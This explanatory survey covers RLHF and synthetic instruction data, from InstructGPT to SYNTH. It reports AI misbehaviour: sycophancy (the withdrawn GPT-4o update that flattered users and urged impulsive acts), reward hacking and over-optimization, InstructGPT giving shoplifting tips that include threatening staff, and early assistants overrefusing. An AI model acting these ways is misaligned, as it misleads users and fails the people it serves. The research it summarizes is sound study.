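In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true score. It held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But a simple log M curve fit almost as well in several runs. The judge was again a model. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted a fixed model's existing answers instead of training a model.

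Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of answers it now has to score. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the true score, so the benefit is largest where over-optimization is worst. InstructGPT made limited use of this remedy, since most of its comparisons involved answers from supervised models.

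*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists more recent approaches, including estimating how uncertain a score is and merging several reward models into one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers should combine limits on drift with changes to the reward itself. Optimizing less does not fix an unreliable reward, and a changed reward still fails under enough optimization.

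### Hedging, length and false confidence

These experiments treat the judge's labels as correct. If labelers reward the wrong thing, a larger reward model trained on more data learns their mistake more accurately. InstructGPT's evasive reply about the cannonball and the pumpkin may be an example, since labelers were told to reward humility.

Developers often try to reduce an unwanted behavior by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how this can cause a different problem. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model, with a penalty for every token it wrote. The largest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose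 from 80% to 84%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Models trained in the same way without the penalty kept their original accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the drop in TriviaQA accuracy and the rise in confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, because qualifications add length, and that reward models tend to score confident answers highly. A developer who checked only the length of the answers would have concluded that the penalty worked.

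The usual tests of a corrected reward model would not have revealed the problem either. They run the reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the damage appears in the new answers a model writes after training on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set alone can distinguish a real improvement from a bias that has moved elsewhere, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Of 30 published works on such corrections, none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of shift. The researchers recommend optimizing against the corrected reward and then measuring at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers.

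### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

When someone asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that "some experts" believe a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. Later research found another cause in human preferences, which can favor sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities.

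In the best-known case, OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

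The GPT‑4o update added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the thumbs data may not be the only cause. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

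The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs feedback, so it probably shared the new reward's bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since promised to add such tests and to let behavior problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

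Shapira and colleagues explain how a bias in people's choices carries over to the trained model. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows with its reward. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing answers have twice the average weight of correcting ones. After training, it agrees 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%, of the time. If it had initially agreed 1% of the time, the rate would rise only to 2%. Training therefore increases agreement with false claims most when the starting model is unsure.

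Whether agreeing answers get more reward than correcting ones depends on how strongly labelers prefer them as well as how often. For example, in nine of ten comparisons, 60% of labelers might favor the agreeing answer, while in the tenth, 99% favor the correction. The log-odds for agreement are then about 0.41 in each of the first nine and −4.6 in the tenth, for a total of about −0.9. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly will score corrections higher on average, even though most labelers favored agreement in nine of the ten comparisons.

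Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user hesitantly suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n increased, best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

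The researchers also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. InstructGPT's rankings came mostly from labelers judging other people's prompts, whereas thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback comes from the users themselves. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with the conjecture but is not a test of it, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

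To keep training from making a model more sycophantic, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that does this and prove that it changes the rest of the model's behavior as little as possible. They have not trained a model this way. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because a model can endorse a claim through tone or omission. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

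Penalties for other habits could affect sycophancy too. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length could in principle encourage sycophancy. In their training runs, however, the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on it.

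## What human feedback changed, and how it became standard practice

The reward model's scores could not show whether InstructGPT's answers had improved, so OpenAI asked human judges again and also ran the models on public test sets.

### How OpenAI tested the models

The main test used prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training data. For each prompt, labelers compared a model's answer with one from the same baseline, the 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The team chose this baseline because its performance was near the middle of the group. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred its answer.

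The design could be unfair to GPT-3, since customers had written these prompts for an early version of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. They also gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour trying out versions of this prompt, and the team used the one that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model.

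### A small model preferred to a large one

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They also preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73% of the time, so training on rankings improved the answers considerably beyond what demonstrations alone had achieved. Labelers who had produced no training data had similar preferences. Results were also similar on prompts written for GPT-3, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on them.

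Labelers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although the smaller model was worse at some other tasks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, it chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-3. It was also much worse at translating French. But customers had mostly asked for something to be written or explained, and a modest attempt at that is more useful to them than a fluent list of further requests.

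On closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labelers also found that InstructGPT more often respected explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. It still struggled when a request combined several conditions, such as a list of ten movies made in the 1930s and set in France.

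The evidence on general truthfulness is weaker. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An automatic grader rated 25% of the largest GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, compared with 69% for the largest InstructGPT. But Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, pointed out that these scores overstated the gains. Human graders found improvements that Ouyang and colleagues call small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

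### Why models tuned on public datasets lost

The researchers also fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections. They used about a million examples from each collection and kept the version of each model that their own reward model scored highest. The FLAN model was trained on about 70 times as many different examples as InstructGPT had demonstrations. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

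InstructGPT's extra training on rankings explains only part of this gap. The model trained on demonstrations alone also beat FLAN and T0, which won 30% and 27% of their comparisons with it. FLAN and T0 did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues blame public datasets' focus on tasks that a program can score. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also say that public datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as those of real users.

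The result shows that a small set of examples close to what users ask for can be more useful than a far larger set of other tasks. But InstructGPT had an advantage in this test because its training and test prompts came from the same service, so the result does not show that FLAN and T0 were poor training data in general. The researchers expected the most broadly capable model to combine both kinds of data.

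### Obedience in both directions

To measure toxicity, the team had the models complete 5,000 sentence openings, some harmless and others already offensive. Perspective, an automatic service, scored the completions from 0 to 1. With no instruction, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.231 and the largest InstructGPT 0.234, so the training had made no difference. With an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.196 while GPT-3's stayed at 0.233. With an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language", InstructGPT's score rose to 0.400 and GPT-3's to 0.285. Given the same instruction, the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reached 0.512, nearly twice the score of a GPT-3 of the same size.

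Training on human feedback made InstructGPT's toxicity depend more on what the user asked for. Changing the instruction shifted GPT-3's toxicity score by about 0.05 and InstructGPT's by about 0.20. When asked for offensive text, InstructGPT produced it even if the opening text was harmless.

The same pattern appears outside toxicity tests. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 responded with more questions, including one about getting away with murder. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical tips, including bribing or threatening an employee. Its training rewarded such answers because it put helpfulness first. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles a request it ought to refuse.

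OpenAI acknowledged at launch that training the models to follow instructions might make them easier to misuse, and called getting them to refuse reliably an open research problem. In the meantime, it reviewed customers' applications, filtered outputs and monitored use. A company can do these things when the model runs on its own servers, but Ouyang and colleagues noted that limiting harmful uses becomes much harder once anyone can download the model.

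Bias did not improve either. The tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measured how evenly a model divides its probability between them, with a perfectly even split scoring 1. On Winogender, a test of gender and occupation, GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, which covers stereotypes more broadly, the scores were 0.410 and 0.413. Asking InstructGPT to be respectful lowered its scores to 0.696 and 0.243. The researchers found no clear pattern in the bias, and thought the instruction made the model more certain of its choices whether or not they were stereotypical. Certainty in either direction lowers the score, so the drop does not prove that the model became more prejudiced.

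### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts made the models worse at several standard tasks. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD contains questions about passages, including some that the passages do not answer, and DROP requires counting or arithmetic on facts in a passage. Both scores measure overlap with the correct answer. The HellaSwag score is the percentage of correct answers, and the translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a human translation.

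| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning | With pretraining term (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
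| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

In the zero-shot tests, the pretraining term recovered about four fifths of the performance lost on SQuAD and two thirds of that lost in translation. With this term, InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

DROP is the exception, as the term recovered only about 15% of the zero-shot loss there. Most of that loss had already appeared in the model trained on demonstrations alone, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause. With solved examples in the prompt, that model matched GPT-3. The tuned models may still have been able to do the arithmetic but no longer gave the bare answers that the scoring requires until examples showed them the format.

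The repair doubled the training time because the model also had to process the extra web text. It was also less reliable than it appears from the table. When the researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long as usual, its scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's but then fell slightly below them.

Ouyang and colleagues cared about these losses because people who need the lost abilities have a reason to use an untuned model instead. A safety technique that causes large losses might then go unused, however well it works. On that view, the modest size of the remaining losses was encouraging for human feedback.

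The tuning also took little computing. GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a full day. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning with the pretraining term took 60, together less than 2% of the original amount. These figures leave out the labelers' pay, but the researchers say that data collection and all training runs, including experiments, cost a fraction of what was spent to train GPT-3. They concluded that more work on alignment was a better investment than a larger model, at least for their customers' tasks.

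Because so little training was needed, OpenAI inferred that human feedback mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but were hard to reach through prompting. The method is therefore cheap only if someone has already paid for a capable base model.

### From the API to ChatGPT

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for customers of its API. It had trained them on the same human feedback data as the models in the paper, but with what it described as a slightly different method.

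Some of OpenAI's models that year followed instructions without any reinforcement learning. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quotes Scale AI, one of the companies that had supplied InstructGPT's labelers, as explaining that text-davinci-002 used only supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated model answers. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with full RLHF, and OpenAI announced it the same week as ChatGPT.

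ChatGPT followed on November 30. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) called it a sibling of InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with slightly different data. OpenAI started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult suggestions from a model. OpenAI added InstructGPT's data, converted into dialogue form. For the reward model, it took messages that the chatbot had written in conversations with trainers, generated several alternatives to each and had trainers rank them. It then ran PPO and repeated the process several times.

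The announcement illustrates the difference with a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT answered as if the premise were true, writing that Columbus "was very excited to be here". ChatGPT's answer corrected the premise, noting that he died in 1506, and then described what he might have thought of the modern country. OpenAI selected this single example, but the InstructGPT team had already reported the same weakness.

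OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT still sometimes gave plausible but false answers, and that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check them against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Demonstrations were also a problem, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, but trainers write from their own knowledge. A model trained to reproduce facts it has not learned may only learn to sound informed. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

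### Anthropic trains for harmlessness too

Anthropic published its own version in April 2022, a few months after InstructGPT. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters and collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any task they liked and chose the better of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful answer. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

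Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted, because a refusal is often both the least harmful answer and the least helpful one. A reward model trained mainly on comparisons for one aim did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other. Training on both kinds worked better, and larger reward models handled the mixture better.

The method of collecting harmlessness data also caused problems. Because crowdworkers picked the worse answer at each turn, conversations became more harmful as they went on, and the data contained few thoughtful responses to dangerous requests. Refusing was easier to learn than helping, and some early versions of the model recommended therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised others to have crowdworkers choose the best answer instead.

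They also reached a more optimistic conclusion about the alignment tax. Small models got worse at standard tests, but models of 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot tests and held steady on few-shot ones. The researchers suspect that larger models forget less during fine-tuning. OpenAI's results with a 175-billion-parameter model seem to contradict this, but the two groups measured different abilities. Of the four tests in the table above, Anthropic used only HellaSwag, on which InstructGPT also improved. However, Anthropic got its gain without a pretraining term, so the training itself probably explains part of the difference.

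To address over-optimization, the team retrained its reward model and assistant roughly every week for about five weeks and had crowdworkers judge the latest assistant's answers. To check that the benefit did not come merely from more data, the researchers trained one model on 44,000 early comparisons and another on an equally large mix of early and later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

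Anthropic kept using human feedback as its methods changed. *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) starts from assistants trained on human judgments of helpfulness and uses a model's judgments to make them harmless. By mid-2023, researchers at Meta listed Anthropic's Claude alongside ChatGPT and Google's Bard as products heavily tuned to human preferences.

### Llama 2 and a million comparisons

That list comes from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied Meta's release of a family of models that anyone could download. *Llama 2* describes in detail how Meta tuned the chat versions, and shows how much the work of tuning had grown since InstructGPT.

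Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons, several times the number of pairs in InstructGPT's rankings. Each of Meta's comparisons was a separate judgment. Many involved long conversations, and the average example was about 800 tokens long.

The number of demonstrations grew much less, to 27,540. Meta began with public instruction data but found much of it too uniform or too poor for a chat assistant. Results improved noticeably when it set aside millions of these examples and used a few thousand better ones from its own vendors. The team then inspected 180 prompts by hand and found that the tuned model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones, so it made more sense to pay people to compare answers than to write them.

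Like Anthropic, Meta separated helpfulness from safety and trained a reward model for each. The helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 81% of the pairs where they rated one answer significantly better, but on only 55% of the pairs they rated nearly equal. The lower figure did not concern Touvron and colleagues, because clear differences matter most for improving the assistant.

Meta collected new comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train five successive versions of the assistant. For the first four, it used only rejection sampling, in which it trained the largest model on that model's own best-of-n answers as if they were demonstrations. It then added PPO. Meta trained the smaller chat models on the largest model's selected answers. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, which was also a kind of alignment tax. Meta had trained it only on answers from the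 version before it, and bringing back the best answers from all earlier versions helped.

### Why outsiders could not repeat it

OpenAI's paper described how to train InstructGPT, but few other organizations could do the same in 2022, because GPT-3 was closed and most could not train a comparable model. By early 2023, public base models of similar quality, such as BLOOM and the first LLaMA, had removed this obstacle. Touvron and colleagues judged that none of them could substitute for a product like ChatGPT.

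The missing step was tuning, which needed people and customers as well as computers. OpenAI could hire contractors, supervise them closely and draw on a steady supply of requests from its own users. A university group had no such users, and experience with FLAN and T0 suggested that public datasets were a poor substitute. Reinforcement learning was also demanding to run. The largest InstructGPT required two networks of 175 billion parameters (the model in training and the supervised model it had to stay close to), as well as a reward model and a reward predictor of 6 billion each. The models OpenAI deployed used a variant it had not yet described. Touvron and colleagues described the tuning of closed products as costly and "often not transparent or easily reproducible".

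Some of the material was public, including the helpfulness comparisons Anthropic had released, but a newcomer lacked a large and varied set of instructions with good answers. Part of Anthropic's work suggested a possible cheaper source. Bai and colleagues needed more prompts for reinforcement learning than their crowdworkers had written, so they showed a large language model about ten good prompts at a time and had it write more. The model wrote 369,000 of the roughly 506,000 prompts they used, and the assistant learned about as efficiently from these as from the ones people had written.

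## How a language model writes instruction data

Bai and colleagues needed their model to write only prompts, but supervised fine-tuning also needs answers. In December 2022, two groups published ways to have a language model write both, and researchers call the result synthetic instruction data. One of the papers, *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), did this without a better model to learn from. The researchers had plain GPT-3 write the tasks and answers, then fine-tuned it on them.

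### From 175 tasks to 52,000

The researchers and their lab colleagues wrote 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example, and put them in a pool. To get new instructions, a program drew eight from the pool, six written by people and two from GPT-3's earlier output to add variety. It listed them in a prompt and let GPT-3 continue the list. GPT-3 tended to respond to a request with more requests, which made it a poor assistant but suited it to this task.

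GPT-3 then sorted the new instructions into classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers, and all other tasks. Its prompt for this step contained 12 classification instructions and 19 others. For non-classification tasks, GPT-3 wrote an input first and then the output. With classification, this order gave lopsided data. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote a correct sentence, so most of the examples would have had the same answer. The researchers therefore had GPT-3 list the possible labels first for classification tasks and then write an input to fit each one.

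A filter kept the pool from filling up with near-copies. A new instruction entered only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The filter guarantees varied wording but not varied tasks. "Write a poem about the sea" (six words) and "Write a short poem about the moon" (seven) share the five words "write a poem about the", so they score 10/13, or 0.77, and the filter rejects the second instruction. "Compose verses on the ocean" asks for nearly the same thing as the first, but shares only "the" with it, so it scores 2/11, or 0.18, and the filter accepts it.

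Simpler rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process. They also removed examples whose output repeated the input and examples that gave different outputs for the same input. This left 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, or worked examples. The average output was only 19 words long. Before fine-tuning, the researchers varied the layout, for instance by sometimes putting "Task:" before the instruction, so that the model would not depend on one format.

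### Why faulty examples were still useful

One of the researchers checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance of each. Of these, 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input and 58% had an acceptable output. Only 54% passed on all three counts, a figure that could be off by about seven points either way with a sample of 200.

GPT-3 could learn from data this poor because it mainly had to learn how to respond to instructions. The data would have been useless for teaching it facts. When Wang and colleagues gave it plain instructions, it usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should have. Even from an example with a wrong answer, a model can learn to follow a request with a certain kind of response and then stop. Most of the faulty examples were partly correct or at least had the right format.

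Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, found much the same in their own machine-written data, of which 56.5% was correct. According to one instruction, the input would contain a list of countries and capitals along with clues for a puzzle. The input contained only the clue that a capital lies on two continents, so the researchers marked the example as incorrect. The output was Istanbul, Turkey. Istanbul does lie on two continents, but it is not Turkey's capital. Despite both flaws, the example trains a model to read the clue and respond to it.

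The errors did make the trained model worse. When Wang and colleagues had text-davinci-003, a later and better OpenAI model, rewrite all the outputs, GPT-3 trained on the new version did 10% better in human evaluation. Adding more data of the original quality helped much less, and the gains nearly leveled off after 16,000 instructions. Consistent errors are probably worse than scattered ones, because they all bias the model in the same direction. The researchers warned that their method could amplify GPT-3's stereotypes and had trouble producing balanced labels.

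### How close it came to InstructGPT

The first test used 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a larger successor to Natural Instructions. The score, from 0 to 100, is the ROUGE-L overlap between a model's answer and the reference answer.

| Model | Instruction data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 | T0's public datasets | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | OpenAI's human demonstrations | 40.8 |
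| GPT-3 | Super-NaturalInstructions training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

The jump from 6.8 to 39.9 overstates how much ability GPT-3 gained. T5-LM, an untuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 25.7 on the same tasks, so GPT-3's 6.8 is a poor measure of its ability. An overlap score drops when a model gives a good answer and then keeps writing.

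For the second test, the researchers wrote 252 tasks like those users might bring, such as drafting emails or writing programs, and each task's writer graded the answers. If answers with minor flaws count as acceptable, the GPT-3 tuned on its own data was 5% behind InstructGPT. It was well ahead of versions of GPT-3 tuned on T0 or Super-NaturalInstructions data. The graders were not independent, but they understood the tasks, and ordinary crowdworkers often would not have.

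The InstructGPT model in both comparisons was text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, not with PPO. Wang and colleagues chose it because its training was closest to their own. Their result therefore shows that GPT-3's own examples could almost replace human demonstrations, but not that they could replace the human rankings used to train the full InstructGPT. Two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did better on the 252 tasks.

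### Stronger teachers and harder instructions

Other generators kept the basic idea but changed the source of the instructions, the answers, or both. Honovich and colleagues needed only 15 human-written examples, about an hour's work. They showed a model three at a time and had it write a fourth. They sampled words with a good deal of randomness when generating tasks, to make them varied, and always took the most probable word when generating answers, to make them accurate. This gave 68,478 examples, which they expanded to 240,670 by having a model paraphrase the instructions.

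An 11-billion-parameter model trained on this data scored 18 points higher on BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, than the same model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions. But the data came from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, so OpenAI had already paid for some of the human work that Honovich and colleagues saved. Training one model on another model's outputs is called distillation.

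Machine-written instructions also tended to be easy. *WizardLM* (2023), from a team at Microsoft and Peking University, addressed this with Evol-Instruct, a method in which a model rewrites existing instructions to make them harder. The model may add a constraint, deepen the question, make it more specific, require more steps of reasoning, or add complicated input such as a table. It may also write a new instruction on a rarer topic in the same field. A rewrite that adds a constraint may add only 10 to 20 words, because suddenly introducing many very complex instructions would harm the trained model.

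The team started from Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which Stanford had made with a simplified version of Self-Instruct. After four rounds of rewriting by ChatGPT, it had 250,000. A filter removed rewrites that added nothing new or copied phrases from the rewriting prompt. It also removed those whose answers were under 80 words and contained "sorry", which the team took as a sign that ChatGPT had struggled to answer. That rule would have removed many polite refusals too.

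The team trained WizardLM, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, on 70,000 of these examples and compared it with Vicuna, a LLaMA of the same size trained on 70,000 of people's conversations with ChatGPT. In human evaluations, WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on the team's own test and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test. WizardLM lost to ChatGPT overall, winning 28.0% of comparisons to ChatGPT's 40.8%, but led 42.9% to 35.0% on the hardest questions. The test had only 218 questions in all, so the lead on the hardest ones is based on few cases.

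### Human answers and empty prompts

Instruction backtranslation starts with an answer and generates the instruction for it. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,200 human-written examples to predict the instruction from the answer, then used it to generate instructions for 502,133 passages that people had written on the web. A second model, tuned on the same 3,200 examples to predict the answer from the instruction, rated every pair on a five-point scale. The researchers trained a new model on the best pairs, had it rate all the pairs again, and kept 41,821.

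Adding more pairs improved the model only when they were the top-rated ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 65-billion-parameter version beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons. LIMA, a model of the same size tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, did so in 62.7%.

Li and colleagues also compared how quickly different datasets improve a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They fitted the curve w = α log N + C, where w is the win rate against text-davinci-003 and N is the number of examples, so each doubling of the data raises the win rate by an amount proportional to α. The value of α was 6.95 for their own data, 5.69 for an improved version of WizardLM's, 1.99 for Alpaca's and 0.22 for an enlarged FLAN collection. WizardLM's and Alpaca's data were both distilled from OpenAI models, so the large gap between them suggests that the method of generation matters a great deal.

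*Magpie* (2024) uses no seed tasks. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. If a program gives such a model only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model continues the text by writing a plausible user request. The program then submits that request and records the answer. With at most 400,000 of these examples, the researchers tuned base models that outperformed the developers' official versions, which had used more than 10 million. Results were weaker on reasoning because few of the requests called for it, and adding a set of reasoning examples helped. The comparison of data sizes makes the method look more efficient than it is, since the model that wrote the examples had already been through its developer's full tuning.

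Later tests show that much also depends on the answers. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on several public datasets and scored it on WildBench, a test built from real conversations. The model scored 26.9 when trained on Magpie's data and 36.2 when trained on real users' requests with answers from Gemma 2 27B, a Google model. It scored only 21.7 when trained on a different set of real requests with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so using real requests does not guarantee better data.

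The researchers' own method changes how the teacher picks each word of its answer. For every possible next token, they compare two probabilities:

score = log p(token, tuned teacher) − log p(token, teacher before tuning)

The program picks the highest-scoring token among those that are plausible under the tuned teacher, so the answers emphasize what tuning added. With identical requests and Gemma 3 27B as the teacher, Llama's WildBench score rose from 48.3 to 54.1, and scores rose in all nine pairings of teacher and student. However, an AI judge rated the answers no better than ordinary ones, so a dataset's apparent quality does not fully predict how well it will train a model.

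### Synthetic instructions as the main training data

All these methods take a model already trained on web text and train it further on a small amount of instruction data. Two projects from 2026 use instruction data for the whole of training.

*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) started with real questions and requests from chat logs, search engines and forums. A small model turned them into about 18 million templates with blanks, such as a request for free apps that convert one file format to another. A second model matched templates to web documents that could fill the blanks and supply an answer, and a third wrote out the request and its answer. At least 80% of each answer had to come word for word from the document, which limits how much the model can invent. A judge model then discarded weak pairs, leaving over a billion examples.

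Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on equal numbers of tokens. After 300 billion tokens, the model trained on FineInstructions scored 33.0% on MixEval, a selection of questions from academic tests, and the one trained on the original documents scored 24.0%. A model trained on an earlier synthetic set of questions and answers scored 27.1%, and is a fairer comparison because the model trained on the original documents had never learned a question-and-answer format. The researchers concede that the FineInstructions model is probably worse at predicting ordinary text.

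The set is also varied. Its instructions draw on 4.3 million templates, and no template accounts for more than 0.09% of the instructions. But the number of templates in use grows slowly, roughly as the number of documents to the power 0.24, so doubling the documents adds only about 18% more templates.

The French start-up PleIAs went further with SYNTH, a dataset described in *It's All Training* (2026). Models trained on SYNTH learn to write, reason and follow instructions in a single stage, without later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. PleIAs started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of them from a list of important topics that Wikipedia's editors maintain. Small models turn the articles into questions, each with a reasoning trace and an answer, and other models add tasks such as arithmetic, editing and creative writing. The dataset has almost 80 billion tokens.

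PleIAs found that a large model tends to reuse a few phrasings even when its instructions change. So for each question, a program randomly picks features such as the type, difficulty, language and kind of user, and the helper model must write a question that fits them. One question in five calls for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on questions with known answers would learn to always give an answer.

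The 600-million-parameter SYNTH model, trained on 158 billion tokens, came within 4.7 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on 22 multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on eight open-ended ones. Qwen3-0.6B had trained on more than 200 times as many tokens. PleIAs also trained two models of the same design, one on Wikipedia text and one on educational PDFs, and gave both a short round of instruction tuning. They scored 26.1% and 25.1% on the multiple-choice tests, close to chance, while the SYNTH model scored 42.2%.

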